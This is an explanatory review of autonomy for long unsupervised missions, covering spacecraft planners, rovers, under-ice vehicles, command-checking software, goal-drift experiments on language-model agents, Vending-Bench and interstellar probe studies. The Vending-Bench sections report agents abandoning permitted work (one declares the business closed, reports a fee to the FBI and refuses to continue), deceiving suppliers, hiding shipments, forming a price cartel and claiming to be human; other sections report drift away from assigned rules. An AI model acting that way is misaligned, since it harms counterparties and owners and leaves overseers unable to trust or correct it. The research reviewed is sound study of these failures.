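The longest trial of onboard planning took place in Earth orbit. Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite that photographed Earth's surface, ran a program called the Autonomous Sciencecraft from 2004 to 2017. In that time it took more than 67,000 images and issued about three million commands, according to JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*.

Tran, Chien and colleagues note in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* (2004) that planning had traditionally been done on the ground. The Autonomous Sciencecraft moved it aboard so that the satellite could respond to what it detected. For instance, if an image showed that a river had flooded, the software could add a goal to photograph the neighbouring areas on later orbits.

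The onboard planner, CASPER, started with a plan and repaired its conflicts one at a time until none remained. If two observations together needed more power than the satellite had, for example, CASPER chose from a set of repairs that engineers had defined, such as moving or deleting one of the observations. Chien (2005) reports that the processor had only about four million instructions a second available for the whole program, so CASPER planned the week in outline and filled in the details about six hours ahead.

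NASA gave the software more authority in steps. In July 2003 the satellite executed commands that CASPER had generated on the ground. That October the software took a calibration image by itself, and early in 2004 it began taking scientific images. From April 2004 it analysed its own images and chose what to photograph next, and in September it completed a 100-hour run. Even in full operation, the planning system did not control manoeuvres or the engine burns that changed the satellite's orbit. A bad burn could waste fuel that nobody could replace, a more serious loss than the image wasted by a poor choice of target.

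Several layers of software checked each plan. An instrument left on too long could overheat, so operators looked for a command to turn it off within the permitted time, and CASPER's model required one. If the instrument still stayed on, the program that carried out CASPER's plans would turn it off, and the satellite's ordinary fault protection was the final safeguard. But engineers had generated some of that program's checks automatically from CASPER's model, so a mistake in the model could have got past both layers. Designers of an isolated system would want at least one layer that did not depend on the planner's model.

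Engineers also wanted to know why CASPER had changed a plan. Its regular report had to fit into 248 bytes, so it recorded the repair CASPER chose but not the alternatives. Engineers could use this record to replay the decisions on the ground if they could recreate the starting conditions. More detailed logs stayed aboard unless operators requested them. On a distant probe with a slow link, the originator might have to rely on such summaries for most decisions.

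The satellite's long service shows that an onboard planner can work reliably for years. It is much weaker evidence of how a planner would perform in isolation. Chien reports about 50 ground contacts in a typical week, or one every three and a half hours on average, so operators had many thousands of chances over the mission to correct or replace the software.

### Rovers on Mars

Perseverance, the successor to Curiosity, also finds its own way across rough ground (Wang, 2025, *Space AI*). People choose where a rover should go, and its software plans the path. The software does not need to handle every difficulty, because a rover can usually stop and wait for its operators. Curiosity checks its condition eight times a second while driving and stops if a relevant measurement, such as its tilt, exceeds a limit (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022, *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*).

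Curiosity can also pick scientific targets with a program called AEGIS, which finds rocks in camera images and aims an instrument at them. NASA at first had AEGIS carry out only some of the steps in planning an observation, and engineers checked what it would have done. They let it perform more steps as they gained confidence, and finally let it make the observation. Operators can use this approach to test a program's choices without accepting the consequences of its mistakes. It takes time and a working link, so an originator would have to finish most of it before losing contact.

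In December 2025 the Perseverance rover drove routes on Mars that a language model had planned on Earth. The model used images and terrain data to propose waypoints, and engineers checked the resulting commands in simulation before sending them to the rover. The rover carried no language model and used its ordinary driving software. The drives are evidence that a language model can do part of a route planner's work when people check the result, but they did not test leaving such a model in charge of a rover.

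### Vehicles under ice

A vehicle deep beneath an ice shelf is usually out of range of even its ship's sound signals, so its operators can only wait where it should come out. Before the dive, they give it a list of waypoints and rules for how far to stay from the seabed and the ice, how to get around obstacles and when to turn back. The vehicle decides much less for itself than the Remote Agent did, but it is completely isolated during the dive.

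After a serious fault in open water, an underwater vehicle can drop a weight, float to the surface and call for help. Under an ice shelf, the same response would pin it against ice that may be hundreds of metres thick, and it could be lost. The vehicle therefore has to determine its location to choose the right response.

Two well-known vehicles were lost under Antarctic ice shelves. Autosub2, a British research vehicle, disappeared under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in February 2005. An inquiry could not establish the cause, but it considered a loss of power and an unintended abort among the likely explanations. Ran, which belonged to the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, had already mapped the underside of the Dotson Ice Shelf when it failed, for unknown reasons, to return from a dive there in January 2024.

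When engineers lose a vehicle under ice, they lose its logs too. They therefore learn least from the worst failures of isolated machines, and the faults they understand tend to be ones the machine survived.

### Levels of autonomy and readiness

European space standards describe four levels of autonomy, E1 to E4, according to how much of a mission's operation takes place aboard.

| Level | What the spacecraft does by itself | Example |
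|---|---|---|
| E1 | Protects itself in an emergency while people control it from the ground | A satellite under direct control |
| E2 | Runs a schedule that people prepared | Voyager's yearly baseline |
| E3 | Changes its operations in response to events | CASPER on Earth Observing-1 |
| E4 | Receives goals and works out how to achieve them | The Remote Agent |

The boundaries between levels are not sharp. CASPER also worked towards goals, but *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), which adapts and renumbers the European levels, places it at the equivalent of E3. A single grade for the whole spacecraft also hides the decisions that matter most. Earth Observing-1 could choose its own targets but not its own orbit, so its operators had in effect granted it different levels of autonomy for different functions.

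The *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* are two scales, each from 1 to 9, for judging whether autonomous software is ready to use in space. A working group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, developed them.

The readiness scale covers how thoroughly the software has been tested and how well it works with its operators. At level 4, the software has run in simulation. At level 8, it has passed every formal qualification test for its mission, and at level 9 it has succeeded on several missions. At level 1 of the trust scale, the designer finds the concept's performance acceptable. Testers must accept and understand the system before operators do, and at level 9 the whole community of operators must accept it, including in conditions known to cause errors.

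Hobbs and colleagues keep the scales separate because operators' trust in software can differ from its readiness. Operators will rely too much on immature software if they trust it, and may switch off mature software that would have helped if they don't. Neither scale specifies what a machine may do without human approval. A mission could use software at level 9 on both and still require a person to approve every engine burn.

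The top level of the readiness scale, level 9, is also hard for an isolated system to keep because it requires continuous monitoring, especially if the software keeps adapting after deployment. A learning system could reach level 9 near Earth and stop meeting that requirement when it lost contact, even if its behaviour had not changed.

### Language models and approval from the ground

In an undergraduate thesis at the University of Toronto, Maranto tested a language model as the main controller of a simulated space probe. The simulation ran in the computer game Kerbal Space Program and placed the probe at Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn. The probe faced a scenario of basic operations, a more advanced one, and one with a goal it could not achieve.

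The model's reasoning and planning got worse as missions became more complex. Maranto found that better prompting and careful choice of how much authority the model had over the spacecraft both helped. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so a current one might well do better in the same scenarios. Maranto also raises a problem that may last longer. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, and a long mission produces far more than that, so the system would have to store most of its history elsewhere and retrieve the right part when needed.

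One way to limit a model's authority is to let it take minor actions freely and require approval from the ground for risky ones. This works well when the risky action can wait. A probe near Mars, for example, could request permission to test new software and get an answer the same day. But approval can come too late in an emergency, and the most dangerous actions are often responses to emergencies. For a machine with no contact at all, requiring approval would permanently ban every risky action.

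### Checking each command before it runs

A program aboard a spacecraft can approve commands in place of a person. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes such a program for CubeSats, small satellites built from standard units. Glass Box checks each action suggested by an AI model against six rules about power, temperature, collision risk, battery charge, radiation and the model's confidence. It approves the action if it passes every rule. If a violation is severe, Glass Box blocks the action, and if it is less severe, Glass Box flags the action and substitutes a safe default.

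The time this takes grows with the number of rules but not with the size of the model, so a short list of physical limits could constrain a model far too large for anyone to verify. People could also examine the rules before launch, even if the model making the suggestions changed later.

So far Glass Box exists only in simulation, and its main example contains what looks like a mistake. A satellite is three minutes from entering Earth's shadow. Its solar panels supply 4.20 watts and its basic systems use 3.70. The model proposes to search an image for wildfires, which would take another 0.52 watts. The power rule requires supply to exceed demand by at least 0.5 watts:

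4.20 − (3.70 + 0.52) = −0.02 watts.

The action fails, so Glass Box flags it and postpones it by six minutes. Barma and colleagues say the satellite will be back in sunlight by then, but it enters the shadow in three minutes and an eclipse at this altitude usually lasts about half an hour, so it will still be in the dark. Eclipses also cause a problem for the power rule. Solar panels produce nothing in the dark, so the rule as written would flag every action during an eclipse, however full the battery was.

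Barma and colleagues used two formal verification tools to check their rules against seven safety requirements. Such tools can show that the rules and requirements are consistent, but not that either describes the satellite correctly. If a satellite near Earth flagged everything for a third of each orbit, engineers would soon notice and could correct the rule, but on an isolated machine the mistake would last as long as the mission.

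Two of the seven requirements also assume that somebody or something is available to respond. One requires the satellite to report any anomaly to the ground within two orbits, which is impossible without contact. The other keeps it in safe mode until "recovery confirmed". If the confirmation has to come from Earth, a satellite that enters safe mode after losing contact will never leave it. If the satellite can confirm its own recovery, the requirement is only as reliable as the software that makes that judgment.

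### Time without supervision

The trials in space involved long operation or broad discretion, but only short periods without human supervision. The Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for less than a day at a time while its engineers watched around the clock. Earth Observing-1 was seldom out of contact for more than a few hours. The vehicles under ice were out of contact for longer relative to the risks they faced, but they followed much simpler instructions. People could take over afterwards in every trial except those in which the vehicle never came back.

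Engineers cannot easily test a decades-long mission in advance. The Remote Agent team's most realistic testbeds ran no faster than real time, and the team completed only 10 tests in four weeks on one of them. Its fastest simulator ran seven times faster than real time. At that speed, one rehearsal of a 50-year mission would take about seven years. Engineers could shorten the rehearsal by skipping quiet periods, as the team did in its own tests, but they would first have to know which periods were quiet. If the system learns, even an uneventful year might change how it behaves in the next emergency.

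None of the spacecraft tested that. Earth Observing-1 carried machine-learned classifiers that sorted parts of an image into snow, water, ice, land and cloud, but CASPER still chose among repairs that engineers had defined. Operators could therefore expect CASPER to respond to a power shortage in 2017 much as it had in 2004.

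## Experiments on AI agents that run for a long time unattended

An agent built around a language model is harder to predict than a planner such as CASPER. It chooses each action based on its standing instructions and a record of what it has done so far. The record grows during a run while the instructions stay the same length, so the record may come to influence the agent's actions more than the instructions do. Researchers call a gradual departure from the assigned goal *goal drift*, and they have measured it in simulations since 2025.

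### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. Each step represented three months of trading. Some messages to the agent pushed it towards the other goal, such as an email arguing that a pension fund needed better returns, but no message directly ordered it to change its goal.

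The main measure of drift compared a run without pressure to a run under pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. A score of 0 meant no drift, and 1 was the maximum.

After 30 steps under pressure, agents with a plain instruction to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while those with a plain instruction to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Scores fell for every model when the instructions also said to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other.

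In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then notice when the fund had grown large enough and switch back. GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put new money into the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But in the hardest runs it kept a few old stocks that it should have sold.

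The other models also did worse at selling old stocks than at buying new ones. An isolated machine could fail in the same way, by carrying out each new instruction correctly while leaving an obsolete activity running.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one token repeated thousands of times, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions explains little of the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the patterns in their own record, although most of the correlations behind that conclusion were not statistically significant. If agents do copy these patterns, a long quiet period is itself a risk because it fills the record with examples of a single routine.

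### Newer models and inherited drift

A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran the fund simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026). None of the newer models drifted noticeably over 30 steps of pressure, but GPT-4o mini, kept for comparison, still did.

The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Each continued a run started by GPT-4o mini and could see the record of that run. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reason at length before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 steps cutting emissions as a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the real goal of profit.

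A maker might plan to replace an ageing model with a better one during a mission. The new model would need the old model's record to determine the machine's condition, but the record could also pass on the old model's mistakes. Deleting the record would prevent this, but it would also erase everything the old model had recorded about worn parts.

Menon and colleagues also ran a test that resembles changing a machine's mandate. After 15 steps, they rewrote the standing instructions to replace the profit goal with an emissions goal and left the rest of the record unchanged. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched too. The researchers did not announce the change in a separate message, though doing so might have helped. Even so, an update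 could reach a distant machine intact and have no effect, and the originator could find out only by watching what the machine did next.

The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They ran each condition only five times in the emergency room and ten times in the fund, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

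### Which instructions give way first

AI agents follow some instructions for longer than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row and one rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check, but the code contained comments in favour of keeping it. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. GPT-5 mini was much more likely to break a rule that opposed security than one that favoured it.

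Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift most easily towards values they acquired in training. But models differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept the rule about the security check, and Grok drifted away from privacy in a different experiment. The tasks came in random order, so later tasks were not harder on average. But each agent had also read more hostile comments by the end, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of a long run and repeated persuasion.

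These rates do not carry over to an interstellar probe, because nobody will be leaving persuasive comments for it to read. The pattern still matters to anyone writing a mandate. A rule that conflicts with a model's training is the most likely to fail, and designers would do better to enforce it with separate software, as Glass Box tries to do for power and temperature limits.

Drift is also hard to catch while it happens. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up from actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end of a task may come after much wasted effort. The paper proposes training a second agent to watch the first and correct it as it works. An isolated machine would have to carry both agents, and the second could drift too.

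### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents stay competent at an easy job over a long period. The agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It ordered goods by email, had them put into the machine, set prices and collected the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and could cover more than 200 simulated days, but most took 5 to 10 hours of real time. The agent saw the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history and could keep unlimited notes.

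Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average over five runs. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had runs that went wrong. On average, Sonnet made its last sale on day 102.

Many of the failures began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in an email, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in one run Sonnet announced that the business had closed, reported the daily fee to the FBI as theft and refused to continue. OpenAI's o3-mini began writing its commands as ordinary sentences, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash did no useful work for hundreds of messages, until it reread the date on an email and started selling again.

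The software kept running after the work had stopped, as in the Remote Agent's deadlock. A timer that checked only whether the agent was producing messages would have missed all of these failures.

The agents do not seem to fail because their memory fills up. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its 30,000-token memory was full, and across nine models the date the memory filled was almost unrelated to the date sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory. Designers therefore may not be able to keep an agent competent just by giving it a larger memory.

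### How newer models changed the results

The second version of the test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the agent's final bank balance. Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, publishes a public ranking, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*. The table combines figures from that ranking with later ones from the company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and two earlier ones from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

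| Model | Average balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

The leading models of 2026 are clearly better at this than those of early 2025, though Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's average has a margin of error of about $1,000, which would be much wider if one of its five runs had collapsed as Sonnet's did. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times what Astra earned.

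A final balance also shows little about why an agent did well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, therefore also examines how performance changes over time and with the size of the business.

The agents' conduct has not improved along with their earnings. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel in a version with several competing machines.

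The agents had been told to make as much money as they could, and they pursued that goal by means their owner might have forbidden. None of this is goal drift, so the agents would pass a test that checks only whether they keep their goal. The problem also occurs outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models for long-running work had acted against instructions.

### Agents with nobody to answer

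Agents may also do very little when nothing prompts them. When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and tended to keep waiting for the next day. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents that ran continuously on Discord, an online chat service. They reacted mostly to people at first and later increasingly to each other, but started few activities themselves. An isolated machine receives no messages, so it might need something like Voyager's yearly schedule to keep it working.

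The OpenLife agents also became easier to tell apart by their writing. If machines of the same design diverge like this, testing one will reveal less about the others as the years pass. *Emergence World* (2026), which offers a way to study drift in groups, ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 simulated days, with the same rules against theft and violence but different models in charge.

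Agents have worked for longer in real businesses, with people nearby. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had agents running seven real vending machines by that month, and its staff restocked the machines for a fee. One early agent lost money and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In 2026, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease and two human employees. The founders say they monitor every interaction.

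According to *Springdrift* (2026), many current agents work in separate sessions and are unsuited to running for months. It proposes software that keeps an agent running continuously and stores its history in a log that allows additions but no changes, so that operators can reconstruct past decisions. Such a log would help a steward who took over a machine decades later, if the communications link could transmit it.

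### Systems that go on learning

The agents in these tests changed only through their records and notes. The numbers inside their neural networks, called *weights*, stayed fixed. A system that also updates its weights can lose old skills as it learns new ones or, conversely, lose the ability to learn. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) explains that researchers call resistance to losing old skills *stability* and the capacity to keep learning *plasticity*.

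The best-known demonstration of plasticity loss is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Dohare and colleagues. They trained a network on thousands of small tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. The tasks did not get harder, but the network's accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th. By then it did no better than a much simpler, single-layer network.

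Later work has identified several signs of the problem. In some networks, a growing number of units stop responding to any input. In others, the weights grow, so a learning step of fixed size changes the network proportionally less and learning slows.

Both signs suggest remedies. Dohare and colleagues kept their network learning by continually resetting a small share of its least useful units. *FIRE* (2026) lists other methods that move weights partway back towards their starting values or keep them from straying too far. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again, which makes each step larger, can restore much of the lost ability to learn. Each remedy could erase something an isolated system still needs, with nobody there to notice.

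Loss of plasticity may be milder outside the laboratory. Most experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks lost less plasticity when the change was gradual. A remote machine's power would decline gradually, but it could also face abrupt changes, such as a thruster failure.

### Fixed models in a changing world

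Freezing the weights before departure would prevent plasticity loss, but a frozen model still becomes outdated. A model that recognises ice in clean images may do badly after years of dust have clouded the camera. A language model would have no information about changes to the law made after its training data ended.

Vela and colleagues (2022) studied this ageing in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They trained four standard types of model on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on data from progressively later dates. Quality declined with time in 91% of cases. Some models performed well for a long time and then failed abruptly, so a good record over the first few years did not guarantee good performance afterwards. Operators on Earth usually respond by retraining the model on recent data. An isolated machine would have to do this learning on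 board, which again risks plasticity loss.

### Radiation and stored weights

Radiation can also change a model without any learning. A single particle can flip a bit in memory, as probably happened to Voyager 2 in 2010, and the effect on a neural network depends on which bit it hits. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which is harmless. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can spoil every calculation that uses the weight.

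Most random bit flips do little harm to a network, but a few critical ones can ruin it. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, searched for the most damaging bits in an image classifier. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits reduced its accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%. This is a worst case, because radiation would be extremely unlikely to hit exactly those 13, but it shows that the number of errors is a poor guide to the damage.

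Engineers protect memory with extra bits that reveal and correct isolated errors, and they can compare a fixed model with a spare copy. A spare copy is less useful for a system that learns, because the launch version gradually goes out of date. The system would have to save new copies as it went, and those might contain undetected errors.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a research organisation, publishes a widely quoted measure of AI progress called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long a model can run unattended. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*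 (May 2026) reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The 16 hours therefore measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human. The model may need far less time, and it fails at tasks of this difficulty half the time. If its results on separate tasks were independent, it would complete ten such tasks in a row about once in a thousand attempts. METR gives only a minimum because it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

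A task's difficulty and its duration can be unrelated. Almost every step in Vending-Bench would take a person a few minutes at most, yet the agents of 2025 broke down over hundreds of steps. A model with a time horizon of forty years could do a project that would take a person forty years, but it might finish in a month, so the result would not show whether the model could run for forty years.

### From ten hours to forty years

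Forty years is about 350,000 hours, or 35,000 times as long as a ten-hour run of the original Vending-Bench. If Luna manages its shop until the lease runs out, it will have worked for about 26,000 hours, or 7.5% of forty years, and people will have been watching throughout.

For some problems, the number of decisions matters more than the hours that pass. An agent that made one decision an hour for forty years would make about 350,000. The longest runs in Arike and colleagues' fund experiment had 74 steps, and the original Vending-Bench allowed 2,000 messages. At the speed of the Vending-Bench runs, 350,000 messages would take five to ten weeks, so researchers could test whether an agent keeps its goal over that many decisions. The test would include only events its designers thought of, and it would not show the effects of forty years of wear on a machine's parts or radiation on its memory.

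Short trials are most useful when the agent fails. An agent that abandons its job after 18 simulated days, as Sonnet did in its shortest run, is unfit for a mission of decades, and engineers can study what went wrong. Success is much weaker evidence of fitness, because testers would need about a million hours without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than once in 350,000 hours. An agent that failed at exactly that rate would still have a 63% chance of at least one serious failure during a forty-year mission.

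Testers could collect a million hours of operation in about six weeks by running a thousand copies at once. But using those hours to estimate how often an old system fails assumes that it fails no more often than a new one, and none of the copies would be more than six weeks old.

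## Design studies of interstellar and self-replicating probes

Nobody can rehearse a forty-year mission before launch, so engineers have used design studies to try to work out what a machine would need to survive one. Some studies concern probes to other stars, where an exchange of messages takes years. Others concern machines that build copies of themselves, most of which no person would inspect.

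*Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report Chapter 5* (2023), a survey of future space technology, concludes that interstellar missions "clearly require true autonomy". This is plausible, but it leaves open how capable the machine must be and who chooses its goals.

### Cruise, arrival and repair

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, examined whether existing AI could run an interstellar mission. According to Universe Today, he thinks it could mostly manage the cruise because software can already handle guidance, navigation and control. The Voyagers have flown for decades on much simpler programs.

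Arrival is harder because the probe has to slow down, reach planets that people have seen only from a great distance, and decide what to do there. Ellery expects this exploration to require abilities close to a human's, since advice from Earth would arrive years too late.

Repair is also difficult, and it must begin before arrival because a century-long voyage will outlast many of the probe's parts. Ellery wants the probe to reorganise itself around failures and mend the damage. To make a spare part, it would need the right material as well as the right shape, because parts of a spacecraft vary in the structural, thermal and magnetic properties they need.

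He also warns that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. If each of 20 parts can be sound, worn or broken, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible combinations. With 40 parts there are about 12 billion billion. Engineers could not write a response to each one, so a probe that needed repairs during its cruise would have to reason about combinations nobody had listed.

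Ellery finds weaknesses in both main traditions of AI. *Symbolic AI* reasons from explicit rules and facts, as the Remote Agent did. People can follow its reasoning, but it tends to fail in situations its rules don't cover. Neural networks can adapt by learning, but even the engineers who build them don't fully understand how they work.

He favours hybrids of the two. In a Markov logic network, for example, each rule has a number for how strongly it holds. The rule that a valve opens on command then makes a stuck valve unlikely instead of impossible, and the system can revise the number with experience. Earth Observing-1 was a simple hybrid that combined learned image classifiers with a rule-based planner.

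Ellery does not think hybrids are ready for an interstellar mission. Deep learning needs a lot of training data, which a new planetary system won't supply, and he says current neural networks cannot learn from single examples. The second objection is weaker against large language models, which were not his main concern. They can often learn a task from one or two examples, but only after training on an enormous amount of material from Earth. Nobody knows how well that training would carry over to the geology of another planet.

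Unless researchers overcome these problems, Ellery expects nothing more ambitious than a rapid flyby by a probe that never has to repair itself.

### Four kinds of probe

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) sorts future probes into four types by what they would do at their destination. The types also differ in how much of the mandate people decide before launch.

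| Type | What people settle before launch | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | The scientific programme and the designs of spare parts | How to handle faults and surprises, and what to do first |
| Philosopher | Broad limits, such as rules against contaminating other worlds | What to investigate and how, and possibly its own goals |
| Founder | The aim of building a place where people can live | Where and how to build it |
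| Ambassador | Rules for meeting an alien intelligence | Whether to observe, make contact, withdraw or destroy itself |

The *Explorer* is closest to present spacecraft. It could recognise features with a trained neural network and schedule its tasks with an algorithm that tries many variations and keeps the best. The objectives used to judge them would stay fixed throughout the mission.

To compare the types, Hein and Baxter use a measure of general ability:

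Π = Σ ν(μ) γ(*g*, μ) *V*

Here *V* is how well the machine achieves a goal *g* in an environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights ν and γ are larger for environments and goals that the machine is more likely to meet. If a machine had one goal and scored 0.8 in one of two equally likely environments and 0 in the other, its total would be 0.4.

They assume that an Explorer scores close to zero anywhere unlike its training data, so its total score falls towards zero as the destination becomes less like the solar system. A real system might keep some of its skill in an unfamiliar place, but the assumption explains why they think a fixed scientific programme suits only a destination that astronomers have already studied well.

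An Explorer with a workshop would have more options, but some could do harm. In one of Hein and Baxter's examples, a probe builds itself a larger telescope aperture, which shifts its centre of mass. The probe then uses more fuel, which shortens its working life.

The *Philosopher* would form hypotheses, test them and plan its own research. Hein and Baxter suggest basing it on a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the new version will earn more reward. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the function that defines the reward, so it could in principle set its own goals. They call its safety an open question.

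Requiring the machine to prove that each change serves its current goals offers some protection. But the proof covers only the goals as written, so if the originator wrote them badly, each rewrite could make the machine better at pursuing the wrong goals.

Hein and Baxter say a *Founder* needs at least as much ability as a Philosopher because it has more tasks and must meet stricter safety conditions. It needs less freedom over its goals, since people have already told it what to build, but its choices could have greater consequences. One version would raise the first generation of colonists from embryos, and Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to instil particular values in them. The mandate would shape these colonists whatever its makers decided, and they would have no say in it.

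One proposal for writing the *Ambassador*'s mandate is for people to publicly debate and agree a policy before launch on how to balance the opportunities of contact against the risk of revealing Earth to a hostile civilisation. The probe would then apply the policy to a situation the policy's writers could only guess at.

Hein and Baxter use a theorem of logic to argue that an Ambassador could not, in general, prove that a more capable alien AI was safe. They also discuss updating an old probe by sending it a more capable AI from Earth. The probe could check that the update came from its originator, but it would still have much the same trouble proving that the new AI was safe.

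They think most of these missions could do without human-level general intelligence, because a set of specialised systems could in principle perform the tasks. Ellery's requirements are stricter. The difference matters for control because people can test a specialised system against a list of tasks much more easily than a general one.

### An AI that sleeps on the way

Hein and Baxter also estimate how much an AI probe would weigh if its computer matched the human brain's processing speed, which they put at 10²⁰ operations a second. They assume computing power per kilogram improves 100,000-fold by 2050. The computer would then weigh 40 tonnes, its solar cells and radiators 100 tonnes each, and everything else 20 tonnes, for a total of 260 tonnes.

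This figure is very uncertain because it assumes a power supply of about 100 megawatts, while the paper's estimates of the power such a computer might need range from 10 watts to 100,000 megawatts.

The probe's solar cells would produce almost nothing between stars, so its main AI would be switched off until it arrived. The AI's goals could not drift on the way, because it would gain no experience, and it might spend far fewer years running alone than had passed since launch. Cosmic rays could still damage the AI's circuits during the trip.

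Something else would have to look after the spacecraft for those decades and wake the AI at the end. Yet Hein and Baxter elsewhere expect the AI to handle maintenance and faults during the flight, and Ellery thinks repair needs considerable intelligence. A real design would therefore need either a nuclear power source or a second, smaller AI that stayed on. The originator would have to trust that second AI for the longest part of the mission.

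### A factory that grows on the Moon

A probe that could replace any of its own parts could almost build another probe. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replicating machines after the Second World War. In one of his models, a machine floating among spare parts follows instructions on a tape to assemble a second machine, then copies the tape into it and switches it on. A mistake in assembly would give the second machine a faulty body, while a mistake in copying the tape would give it different instructions.

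In the summer of 1980, eighteen educators and fifteen NASA engineers studied how advanced automation might serve space missions over the next 25 to 50 years (Freitas, 1981, *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study On Advanced Automation*). One proposal was a factory on the Moon that could enlarge and reproduce itself. Their full report is NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982).

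An ordinary lunar factory would eventually wear out or exhaust the minerals around it, and people would have to travel there to rebuild it. The team wanted to avoid those journeys by landing a 100-ton "seed" that could do the rebuilding itself.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how the seed factory would grow. Paving robots melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for a foundation, and mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the site. One part of the factory extracts useful elements from the soil, another makes parts, and a third assembles the parts into machines, including more of the factory itself. The complex spreads outward until it reaches an adult size set in advance.

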